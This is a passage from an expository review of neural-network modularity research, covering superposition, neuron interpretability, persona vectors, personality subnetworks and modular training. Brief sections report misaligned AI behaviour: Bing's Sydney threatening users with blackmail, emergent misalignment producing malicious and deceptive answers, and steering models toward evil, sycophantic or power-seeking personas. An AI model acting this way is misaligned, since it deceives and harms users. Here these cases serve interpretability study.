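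In Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, dividing up whole units gave a ratio of 1.1 for style, where 1 means no separation. Rotation raised it to 7.2 and the linear map to 16.1. The ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other families of vision models showed the same ordering, but in the ResNets, an older design, even the linear map barely separated style from content.

Training with random labels produced no separation. Trying to separate the exact content of a handwritten digit's image from the digit's identity also produced none, as that separation is impossible when the content determines the identity. The method evidently detects structure that exists in the activity. However, some of the maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, meaning they stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, and the limit did not always restrain them much.

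The language experiments compared paraphrases, which keep a sentence's meaning, with sentences that keep its grammatical template but use other words. The score is 0 if the two subspaces retrieve a kind of match equally well and 1 if only the intended subspace retrieves it. When only the nearest neighbour counted, dividing up the units of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) scored 0 for both grammar and meaning, while the linear map scored 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning.

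Shared words may explain part of this. Saha and colleagues point out that paraphrases often share words. Their sample sentences with a common template also share some, such as "through" and "when", although few tokens matched at the same position. They also averaged the activity over all the tokens in a sentence, a quantity the language model itself never computes.

By the definition of a functional module, these results cannot count as evidence of modules until someone removes the subspaces. Saha and colleagues propose removing the content subspace and checking whether the model loses its ability to recognise objects but can still judge textures. They found that the style subspace better predicted activity in early visual areas of the human brain, while the content subspace better predicted activity in higher areas. This shows that the division is useful for describing brain activity, but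 not that the vision model relies on it.

### When there are more features than neurons

In the drawing, two neurons carried two signals. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting unrelated features overlap. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word is a plural".)

Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with a strength of 1, later layers read 1 along its direction and −0.5 along each of the others. A unit that outputs 0 for negative inputs removes the two false readings. If two features are active at once, each reads only 0.5, and if all three are active, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only for features that rarely occur together.

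This makes clean removal impossible. Removing the first feature's direction lowers the reading of the second from 1 to 0.75, and no rotation or other linear map can give three features separate axes in two dimensions. In large models each overlap is much smaller. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, removing one random direction weakens an unrelated feature by 1/4,096 on average, and removing 400 such directions would weaken it by about a tenth. Removing one direction can therefore be quite selective even under superposition, but removing a module made of hundreds of features may not be.

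*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, the observation that many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. Superposition is only one possible explanation of polysemanticity. The tilted axes in the drawing are another, since both neurons respond to two unrelated tasks even though there are only as many signals as neurons.

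Superposition also does not rule out modules. Suppose three addition features share neurons 1 and 2, and three translation features share neurons 3 and 4. Every neuron carries several features, but removing neurons 1 and 2 destroys addition and leaves translation intact. Saha and colleagues make the same general distinction between feature overlap, which concerns storage, and double dissociation, which concerns which functions fail together.

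The usual tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied it to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The method revealed curve detectors that researchers had not found among single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

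In language models, neurons have turned out to be better units than many researchers assumed. Arora and colleagues compared subject-verb agreement circuits made of MLP neurons with ones made of sparse autoencoder features, and the two were about equally small under their best attribution method. Where they measured the activity mattered much more. Circuits of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of single entries in the vector that the same MLP blocks write to the residual stream.

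Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear step acts on each MLP neuron separately, which favors features that line up with neurons, while nothing comparable happens to the entries of the output vector. If so, whether neurons or directions are the better unit depends partly on which part of a transformer the experimenter tests. But a separate nonlinear step for each unit is not enough to line features up with neurons, because tanh networks have one too.

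### Does each neuron have one main job?

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenges the evidence that led many researchers, including him, to accept superposition. He thinks most apparently polysemantic neurons have one central concept with related offshoots, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

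His best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he and his co-authors presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now regards it as a detector of V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), it also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. These extra cases are the strongest part of the argument, because an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars would give no reason to expect a response to pool tables. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) mentions a revision of 30 October, in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

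He also gives estimates for language models. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity.

| Audit | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons that his project at OpenAI could interpret | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| | Poles with two related jobs | About 7% |
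| | Poles not yet understood | 2–4% |

As Mowshowitz points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The model, the tools and the thing counted all differ. Counting poles also makes a high figure more likely, since a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two clean poles. The comparison within GPT-2 XL is more informative because the model's weights have not changed since 2023. The whole rise to 70% must therefore come from better tools or a more generous standard, though we can't tell from the figures alone how much each contributed.

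The main dispute is over what counts as a single-meaning neuron. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the study of self-repair in single attention heads, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he thinks the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

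People who look hard enough can find a common theme in almost any collection. One could measure this by mixing the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons, presenting them as one neuron, and counting how often the auditors still find one main job. A figure of 90% for real neurons would mean much less if the auditors also found one main job in half of the mixtures than if they found one in only a twentieth of them.

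Nanda's other objection is that knowing the main thing a neuron responds to does not guarantee a complete account of what it does, even if every label is right. A neuron that detects pointed objects might take part in something quite different when it is active together with another neuron, and describing either one alone would miss this.

Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit as preliminary. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters and has promised the details in a technical companion paper. That paper had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the dispute. Until it is published, the study by Arora and colleagues is better evidence, though for a more modest claim, because they tested their neurons by intervening on them. In one case, steering small sets of neurons that linked a city to its state changed which state capital the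 model named.

### What single-meaning neurons would imply about modules

If most neurons do have one main function, searching for modules among neurons is more promising. Unrelated abilities would be less likely to share neurons, so removing the neurons behind one ability would be less likely to damage another. Groups of neurons, such as the six that determine the word after "an", would also be more natural candidates for modules than arbitrary subspaces.

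A neuron can have a single meaning without being a module. Suppose a neuron responds only to numbers ending in 7. The model may use it for sums, dates, prices and bus routes, in which case removing it would harm all of them a little. If Cammarata is right about the V-shape neuron, it has one visual function, which helps the model recognize cats, cars and pool tables, so it is no better as a module for cats than it was when it seemed to have a mixture of meanings.

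The jobs he describes are also much smaller than an ability. One of his neurons tracks the feeling of righteousness when a bargain purchase turns out better than the expensive alternative. An ability such as arithmetic or social reasoning would need a great many such neurons, and the meaning of each one does not determine whether the whole group can fail without impairing other abilities. Only a lesion to the group can test that. The same applies to a single direction that changes a model's persona, even if the direction is easy to interpret.

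Reliable meanings would help most where lesions are weakest, as in telling the neurons that add from those that only carry the plus sign.

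## Can one part switch a whole set of behaviours on or off?

A part of the network that controls a persona would greatly change a few kinds of behaviour at once, whereas a neuron for numbers ending in 7 affects many tasks a little. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 took on an alter ego called Sydney that declared its love for users and threatened them with blackmail. These two behaviours would form a coordinated package if a single part of the network had brought out both.

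### What a part must do to control a package

Suppose a language model becomes rude, dishonest and reckless when its system prompt (the instructions given before a conversation) tells it to be hostile. An experimenter suspects that one part of the model, P, controls all three behaviours. The invented results below would support this idea.

| | Rude replies | Invented sources | Reckless medical advice | Correct sums |
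|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2% | 3% | 1% | 95% |
| Ordinary prompt, P activated | 81% | 64% | 58% | 93% |
| Hostile prompt | 85% | 70% | 60% | 94% |
| Hostile prompt, P ablated | 6% | 5% | 3% | 94% |

Activating P produces all three behaviours, and ablating P removes them from a model that was hostile without steering. Arithmetic ability remains after either intervention. Each behaviour has its own column because a single "hostility" score could rise because of increased rudeness alone.

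The replies must also fit the prompt. A hostile model should write a nasty poem when a user asks for a poem and give careless advice when a user mentions a headache. If it answered both with the same insult, P would control only that insult. Chawla and Dhiman found this problem when they tried four published recipes for giving Qwen3.5-4B a personality by pushing one neuron. Pushing the "Partner" neuron inserted words such as "partner" without changing how the character treated people, and pushing the "Sleepy" neuron introduced sleep as a topic. The other two recipes made the model echo the prompt, drop its role or repeat itself.

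Random controls matter here too, because behaviours may change together after almost any lesion, as they did in Hinton and Shallice's reading network.

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, starts to give malicious or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI identified directions in the model's activity that control this change, which they called persona features. Steering the model along these directions could bring out or suppress the misaligned answers.

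This is a good candidate for a package because the training data contained only one of the behaviours, so the others were probably already linked to it. One explanation is that the model had previously learned to imitate untrustworthy characters, and strengthening one of them was the easiest way for training to produce more insecure code.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues, whose work Anthropic published in 2025, developed a general recipe for finding a direction that controls a named trait. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe and extend it. The experimenter writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for the trait and the other discouraging it. The model answers the same 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 replies. The persona vector for a layer is the difference between two averages,

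*v* = (1/|*T*|) Σ *h*(*x*) − (1/|*N*|) Σ *h*(*x*),

where the first sum runs over the replies *T* that show the trait and the second over the neutral replies *N*. For each reply, *h*(*x*) is the layer's activity averaged over the reply's tokens.

Suppose a layer's activity consists of only two numbers, which average (5, 2) in humorous replies and (3, 1) in neutral ones. The difference, *v*, is (2, 1). Adding *v* to the activity in neutral replies moves its average to (5, 2), the average the humorous prompt produces. Adding 2.5*v* moves it two and a half times as far.

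These vectors can change behaviour considerably. According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy*, an "evil" vector led to unethical replies, a sycophancy vector to excessive flattery, and a hallucination vector to an invented recipe for Martian soup. The method also worked for politeness, humour and apathy, and needed only a clear definition of the trait.

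Because the formula is so general, finding a persona vector doesn't prove that the network has a separate part for the trait. Like a localizer, the formula always returns something. The vector also picks up everything else that the prompts changed. If the evil replies were shorter than the neutral ones, the vector would include some of the difference between short and long replies.

The scoring also leaves open whether a whole set of behaviours changes together. Izawa and colleagues, following Chen and colleagues, had another language model rate each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. A high score for "evil" does not show whether lying, cruelty and reckless advice all increased or only one of them did.

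Checking that unrelated abilities survive is harder than it seems. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning chronically helpless) and had each reply rated for coherence. Coherence fell as the steering grew stronger, and it fell earlier and faster when they steered towards a persona than away from it. But scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even when the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, declined modestly, and only after coherence had begun to collapse.

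The form of the test may explain part of this. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response, and the response to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, so steering had little opportunity to do harm. An experimenter who measured only MMLU would have concluded that steering left the model's other abilities intact. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself found that using persona vectors to suppress a trait after training made the model less capable.

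### Personality subnetworks that share almost all their weights

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for personas in the weights instead of the activity. They ran a model on text written in a persona and gave the weight from input *j* to output *i* the score

*S*ᵢⱼ = |*w*ᵢⱼ| × *A*ⱼ,

where *A*ⱼ is the average size of input *j*'s activity on that text. A weight of 0.5 on an input that averages 2 scores 1.0, which beats a weight of 0.8 on an input that averages 1. For each output they kept the weights with the highest scores and deleted the rest. The method resembles the learned masks of Csordás and colleagues but needs no training.

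For opposite personas, Ye and colleagues also used a contrastive score,

*S*ᵢⱼ = |*w*ᵢⱼ| × φ((μ₊ − μ₋) / √(*s*₊² + *s*₋² + ε)),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activities under the two personas, *s*₊² and *s*₋² are their variances, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and φ is a rising function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The fraction is close to a localizer's *t*, so this method combines a localizer with the size of each weight.

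The researchers tested the method on Myers–Briggs types, which sort people into 16 personalities by four either-or choices, such as introvert or extravert. They deleted 60% of the weights in the pruned layers of Llama-2-13B. The subnetwork for one extraverted type scored 12 to 13 on extraversion, compared with 9 for the intact model. They then compared contrastive pruning with prompting and fine-tuning on questions about three kinds of AI behaviour. The table gives accuracy for the same model, with the better of two contrastive methods in each row.

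| Behaviour | Prompting | Contrastive pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 41.0% | 56.5% | 64.0% |
| Seeking wealth | 44.0% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Identifying hallucinations | 58.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Pruning beat prompting every time, but if the power-seeking questions offer two answers each, 56.5% is not far above guessing.

The subnetworks for different personalities are almost the same, although the word "subnetwork" suggests a separate part. The masks for introverts and extraverts differed by 1.34% on average, and those for two of the other pairs by about 0.75%. If these figures are shares of all the weights in the masked layers, and each mask keeps 40% of them, the introvert and extravert masks share more than 98% of their weights. Switching personality often failed where the masks differed least. A network pruned for one type tended to behave like a neighbouring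 type, and near the output, the activity of two such networks had a cosine similarity of 0.988.

The pruned networks show that 40% of the weights are enough to express a personality, but this is a weak result because nearly all of those weights are also used for the opposite personality. Deleting the other 60% may itself change how a network answers a questionnaire, so a network pruned with a mask based on neutral text would be a better baseline than the intact model. To test whether one part controls a whole set of behaviours, an experimenter could delete from the intact network only the small share of weights that distinguish two personas, then check whether several traits disappear while other abilities survive.

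### Three heads for six personas

A persona vector taken from the residual stream may also contain signals unrelated to the persona. Izawa and colleagues suspected that strengthening these signals made the steered text incoherent. They therefore looked for where the persona enters the stream by calculating persona vectors at the input and output of every attention and MLP block. In both models, the vector's direction in the stream changed sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed much the same through the remaining layers.

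To divide that layer's persona vector among its heads, they gave each head *i* the score

*s*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ · *v*,

where *v*ᵢ is the difference that the head writes between persona and neutral replies, and *v* is the sum of these differences over all heads in the layer. The scores in a layer add up to the squared length of *v*, so each is a share of the whole. In each model the same three heads had high scores for all six personas. Steering any one of them raised trait scores, although the head with the largest effect depended on the persona. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

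They also tested ablation by giving Qwen prompts that called for a persona and setting high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then also in layer 15, and then also in layer 19. Trait scores fell sharply. They did not fall sharply when random heads were removed, or when the high-scoring heads were removed from two layers where steering had had little effect. Coherence and MMLU scores remained stable, and IFEval scores did not drop as long as the ablation was limited to layers 20 and 15. This result meets more of the conditions for a package than steering alone does, because the part is necessary for the persona and the model still works without it.

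But the same heads served the evil, humorous and helpless personas, so they are not a module for any one persona. They may not be a module for personas in general either. The prompt described the persona, and the heads might only pass that description to the layers that act on it. The IFEval result is some evidence against this, because the model still followed other instructions, but different heads could carry instructions about an answer's format. A better test would train the persona into the weights, so that no prompt describes it, and then ablate the heads.

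Izawa and colleagues also compared steering the three heads with steering larger parts of the network. For each location, they varied the steering strength and calculated the average trait score, out of 100, they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above.

| Where they steered | Making Qwen humorous | Making Llama hallucinate |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP block | 17.8 | 26.4 |
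| Residual stream after the attention block | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Output of the whole attention block | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Style modulation heads only | 60.7 | 38.5 |

Steering worked best at the heads in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered both models and both strengthening and suppressing a persona. Three of the four exceptions involved making Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. Those personas involve more than a manner of speaking, and Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful replies come from more complex circuits, which partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and following instructions. The heads may therefore control style best, while a set of behaviours like the one in emergent misalignment may depend on more of the network. The researchers also found similar heads in two larger models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, where they were spread over several layers.

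The studies disagree about where personas are located. Izawa and colleagues found that steering the output of feed-forward (MLP) blocks had little effect, whereas Ye and colleagues concluded that personality depends mainly on these blocks, because their masks for different personas diverged more there than in attention. Neither result is decisive. Izawa and colleagues multiplied each block's persona vector by 2.5, so they steered blocks with short vectors only weakly. Ye and colleagues' masks for introverts and extraverts differed by 1.44% in the feed-forward blocks and 1.28% in attention, and their masks for another pair differed by 0.76% and 0.75%.

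### From 20,000 neurons to several hundred

Steering MLP neurons can change a model's personality. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the Big Five, psychology's standard personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An earlier method, NPTI, changed about 20,000 neurons per trait in Llama-3-8B and seriously damaged the model's mathematical ability. Zheng and colleagues suspected that most of those neurons had little to do with personality.

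They gave the model 1,000 pairs of texts, one high and one low in the trait, and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token. For each neuron they calculated Cohen's *d*, the difference between its average activations on the high and low texts divided by its standard deviation. A neuron that averages 2.0 on one set and 1.2 on the other, with a standard deviation of 0.8, has a *d* of 1. Unlike a localizer's *t*, *d* does not grow with the number of examples. They kept neurons whose *d* exceeded a threshold such as 0.8, in either direction, and whose difference was also large in absolute terms. They then steered these neurons, which they report were about 0.5% of the total, by adding or subtracting a multiple of each neuron's average difference.

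The table compares the two methods. It lists losses in percentage points, first for raising the trait and then for lowering it. The intact model scored 75.4% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and 66.4% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

| | NPTI | DPN-LE |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected for each direction | About 21,000–22,000 | About 710 |
| Average trait score (out of 10) | 9.43 | 9.11 |
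| Average fluency (out of 10) | 9.86 | 9.08 |
| Loss on GSM8K | 16.0 / 40.8 | 10.3 / 5.1 |
| Loss on TriviaQA | 5.1 / 6.5 | 6.2 / 8.2 |

Choosing fewer neurons greatly reduced the harm to mathematics, especially when the researchers lowered a trait. However, factual recall fell slightly more than with NPTI, and the text became less fluent. Asking for the trait in a prompt instead gave a trait score of 8.69 and a fluency score of 9.83. Steering with several hundred neurons is therefore more selective than steering with 20,000, but those neurons are not clearly separate from the model's other abilities.

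Lowering openness with NPTI reduced the GSM8K score by 66 points, and some of that drop might come from the persona. A model playing someone incurious might brush off a maths problem, as Chawla and Dhiman's guarded character did, and its low score would then reflect another behaviour in the set. If the model instead worked through the problem and got it wrong, the steering had probably damaged its arithmetic. Telling the two apart would require reading and sorting the wrong answers.

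Like any localizer, the selection method may pick neurons that no later layer uses. Steering the whole group shows that some of its neurons affect personality, but not that each one does, or that the model needs any of them to express the trait when prompted to.

### How much can one neuron control?

To find the single neuron that they pushed, Chawla and Dhiman wrote a guarded reply and an eager reply to each of eight messages, such as "Can we meet again soon?", and compared every neuron's activity on the two. Their score was

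*q* = (‖*w*‖ / *m*) × average(*a*_guarded − *a*_eager),

where ‖*w*‖ and *m* are the two lengths from their dose formula, those of the vector the neuron writes and of a typical residual vector. This puts the score in the same units as the steering dose, so the two can be compared directly. If a neuron had a *q* of 0.05, a dose of 0.3 would push it six times as far as the usual difference between guarded and eager replies.

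The neurons Chawla and Dhiman found depended on how they worded the replies they compared. When they first compared guarded replies with those of an ordinary AI assistant, the top neurons either did little or made the character sound like a disengaged help desk. They found the neuron that made the character more distant only after writing both kinds of reply in the character's own voice.

The researchers could switch the character's manner back and forth within a conversation by pushing this neuron in one direction for some replies and in the opposite direction for others. By the ratings of three language models, the character moved in the planned direction in 21, 19 and 18 of 24 planned changes of mood, compared with 7, 9 and 8 when a random neuron was pushed on the same schedule. One rater's scores for how distant the character seemed averaged 3.38 out of 5 for the cool replies and 1.55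 for the warm ones, almost the same as the 1.56 without steering. The push towards warmth therefore seems to have restored the steered model's usual eagerness rather than added to it, though 1.56 is so close to the bottom of the scale that extra warmth might not have registered.

The effect also depended on the character prompt. On six ordinary assistant tasks without a character, the same dose lowered average warmth only from 3.28 to 3.06, and ratings of how well the model did them hardly changed. Chawla and Dhiman therefore call the neuron context-dependent.

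These results do not show that the neuron controls a whole set of behaviours. Warmth and distance are nearly two measures of the same manner, and Chawla and Dhiman did not score behaviours that could easily vary independently, such as honesty and kindness. They also did not ablate the neuron. Ablating it and then prompting the model to play a guarded character would show whether the model could still be guarded without it.

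Other single neurons switch simpler behaviours. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) describes a neuron in Qwen3-4B that controls the language of a reply and can override an instruction to answer only in English. Gradients rank it in the bottom few percent for this behaviour, so a gradient-based search would have missed it. The paper also describes neurons that force answers to arithmetic questions into a fixed template, such as an opening about logical deduction, without changing the content. The paper scores these neurons by how uniform the replies become, whereas a behaviour package should produce replies that vary with the prompt.

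Pushing neurons at random can also commonly change a model's persona. In one exhaustive trial, each of a language model's 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and then down, and the model had to answer "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (about one in 26), it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, and slightly more replies were off topic. The trial tested only one behaviour, so the count does not measure how often a push switches a whole set of behaviours. It suggests, though, that a new self-description after a strong push is weak evidence that the neuron is involved in identity when the model runs normally.

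### Does the part produce the behaviour or select it?

A part that controls several behaviours could be the mechanism that produces them or only a selector for skills computed elsewhere. In the hostile model, a mechanism would generate the insults and invented sources itself, whereas a selector would only signal that replies should be hostile, and the rest of the network would determine how to write a hostile poem or a hostile answer about a headache.

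Steering with a fixed vector nearly always favours the selector reading. The experimenter adds the same numbers at every token in every conversation, so the rest of the network has to compute anything specific to the prompt, such as a joke about the user's cat or a false claim about a particular drug. With the same constant offset applied to Chawla and Dhiman's neuron, the character declined an invitation but suggested an alternative, dodged a sum, and still greeted news of a new job with "OMG that's insane". The offset alone could not have determined these replies. The neurons that impose a template while the arithmetic continues as before also look like selectors.

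The style modulation heads are a less clear case, because their activity changes with the input during normal operation. They might determine which persona suits a conversation, or they might only pass on the persona description from the prompt. A part that selected the persona would be a functional module for that task, even if it produced none of the resulting behaviour.

The table gives three experiments that could help to separate these possibilities, with the result that each one predicts.

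| Experiment | Mechanism | Selector | Carrier of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the part, then ask a normally polite model to write an insult for a play | It cannot | It can | It can |
| Ablate the neurons for one behaviour elsewhere, then activate the part | All the behaviours appear | That behaviour is missing | That behaviour is missing |
| Ablate the part in a model that acquired the persona by training, with no prompt to describe it | The persona disappears | The persona disappears | The persona remains |

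If the model can still write an insult on request after the ablation, the ablated part cannot be the only mechanism for insults. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have lost the ability to compose an insult, or it might have kept the ability and lost the only signal that triggers it. Adding that signal back directly at the input of the later layers would distinguish the two cases, because the insults should return if the ablated part was a selector.

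The second experiment requires a part that is known to serve only one of the behaviours, and few such parts are available. Suppose an experimenter had found neurons that a model needs for inventing sources but not for being rude. If the experimenter removed those neurons and then activated the hostile persona, the model should be rude and reckless but not invent sources. If it still invented them, the persona part might be producing them itself, or backup neurons might have taken over, so the experimenter would also have to check what the remaining neurons were doing.

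## Can training make modules that can be removed cleanly?

Researchers trained nearly all the networks described so far only to perform their tasks, and looked for modules afterwards. Training can also encourage separation, for example by penalising connections between groups of units or by controlling which weights each training example can change. Researchers then know where a module should be and can use ablation to check whether it is there.

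### How tasks interfere with each other

Two tasks interfere during processing when a network uses the same units for both at once. If one unit carries the sum of two signals, a later layer that receives 7 cannot distinguish signals of 3 and 4 from signals of 5 and 2.

Tasks can also interfere during learning. Suppose two tasks share a single weight *w*. The first has the loss (*w* − 1)², which is lowest at *w* = 1, and the second has the loss (*w* + 1)², which is lowest at *w* = −1. At *w* = 0 the gradients are −2 and +2, so they cancel when the tasks are trained together, and each loss stays at 1. If the tasks are trained one at a time, progress on either undoes progress on the other. If each task has its own weight, both losses can reach 0.

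This can lead ordinary training to separate some functions but not others. If both tasks needed *w* = 1, sharing the weight would let each benefit from the other's examples. Conflicts are common when a network learns tasks one after another. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) notes that some methods for such training reserve a subset of weights for each task.

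In a well-known early example of spontaneous separation, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a convolutional network in 2022 to recognise both faces and objects. The network largely split into two parts. Removing the units that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects did the reverse. Interference between the tasks could explain the split, but so could the difference in appearance between faces and objects. A test of interference would keep the images the same and vary how much the tasks conflict.

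### Penalising connections between groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried to produce modules by changing what training rewards. They divided the neurons on either side of a weight matrix into four groups and measured

*C* = Σ_same *W*ᵢⱼ² / Σ_all *W*ᵢⱼ²,

where the upper sum includes only weights that connect neurons in the same group. If a matrix has one weight of 3 inside a group and one of 1 between groups, *C* is 9/10. Training minimised the usual loss minus a multiple of *C*. The researchers assigned the groups arbitrarily, because starting from better groups made no difference in the end.

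The penalty easily changed the wiring. Two rounds of fine-tuning raised *C* from 0.24, about chance level, to 0.97 in the small language model Pythia-70M. But the groups did not become more specialised. In an image classifier trained with the penalty, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in a classifier trained without it also specialised in particular classes. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model on chemistry questions, they found hardly any specialisation with or without the penalty, and the model with the penalty performed worse. Their results for GPT-2 are hard to use because the same chart is interpreted in opposite ways in the main text and the appendix.

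The penalty did make circuits smaller. Circuits for the ten image classes averaged 61% more parameters in the ordinary classifier than in the clustered one. By the researchers' count, the penalised connections made up only 0.4% of the classifier's parameters, so deleting them cannot account for the difference.

The lack of extra specialisation is not very surprising, because even when the groups are separated within one matrix, earlier layers can still send them all the same information and later layers can still mix their outputs. The penalty also has no term for tasks. As in Béna and Goodman's experiments, strong structural modularity did not guarantee separate functions.

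A similar approach worked better on a simpler problem. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, to move through small grid worlds while encouraging sparse, local connections in the agents' networks. The networks developed separate navigation modules for different axes, and direct changes to the weights supported this interpretation. Movement along two axes probably divides more naturally into parts than answering chemistry questions does.

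### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted connections throughout the network without assigning any groups. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many computations.

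For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activity. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. They were necessary as well as sufficient, since removing a circuit's few units from the intact model severely impaired performance on its task.

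One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve other tasks, so the circuit would count as a functional module only if removing it left performance on those tasks mostly intact.

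Gao and colleagues also predicted mistakes from what a circuit computed. Their model decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A very long nested list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model use too few closing brackets. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A confirmed prediction like this is better evidence than a lesion alone that the circuit does the counting instead of only carrying a signal that another part needs.

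Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, went down to single weights. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied:

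recovery = 1 − (*L*_rule − *L*₀) / (*L*_removed − *L*₀).

Here *L*₀ is the intact model's loss, *L*_removed is its loss without the weight, and *L*_rule is its loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. A rule had to recover at least 75% of the effect and apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply could recover no more than 25%.

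In repeated tests on new text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights passed in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and 9.6% passed in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to describe, though most still failed the test. The rules mostly concerned one or two neighbouring words, and they describe when a weight matters rather than what it computes.

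Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They have not managed to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Giving each expert a role

A mixture-of-experts model contains several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. A learned router usually chooses the experts, but Roland and colleagues cite evidence that this does not reliably give each subject its own expert. In a 2026 model, AlKhamissi and colleagues instead assigned separate experts roles modelled on human brain networks, such as language and social reasoning. Removing an expert impaired the kinds of task it had been trained for.

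Assigning a module a role during training may not make the corresponding ability removable if the training data are poorly labelled. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) tested a design called DEMix on children's stories. One expert handled stories that mentioned trees or forests, and the other handled the rest. When some of the forest stories lacked labels, deleting the forest expert made the model better at predicting forest stories. The other expert had learned about forests from the unlabelled stories and had far more training in ordinary language.

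### Controlling where a network learns

Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing to deal with this problem. The network processes every example normally, but during the backward pass the experimenter multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a mask,

*g̃* = *m* × *g*.

When *m* = 1, the example can change the weights behind that point as usual, and when *m* = 0, it cannot change them through that point. Different examples have different masks, so the experimenter can direct learning about one subject to one part of the network.

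In a small demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first half of these numbers and 5–9 to the second half, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. A new decoder trained on only the second half could redraw 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. A compression learned from one set of digits normally works well for the other set too, so the task itself did not cause this separation.

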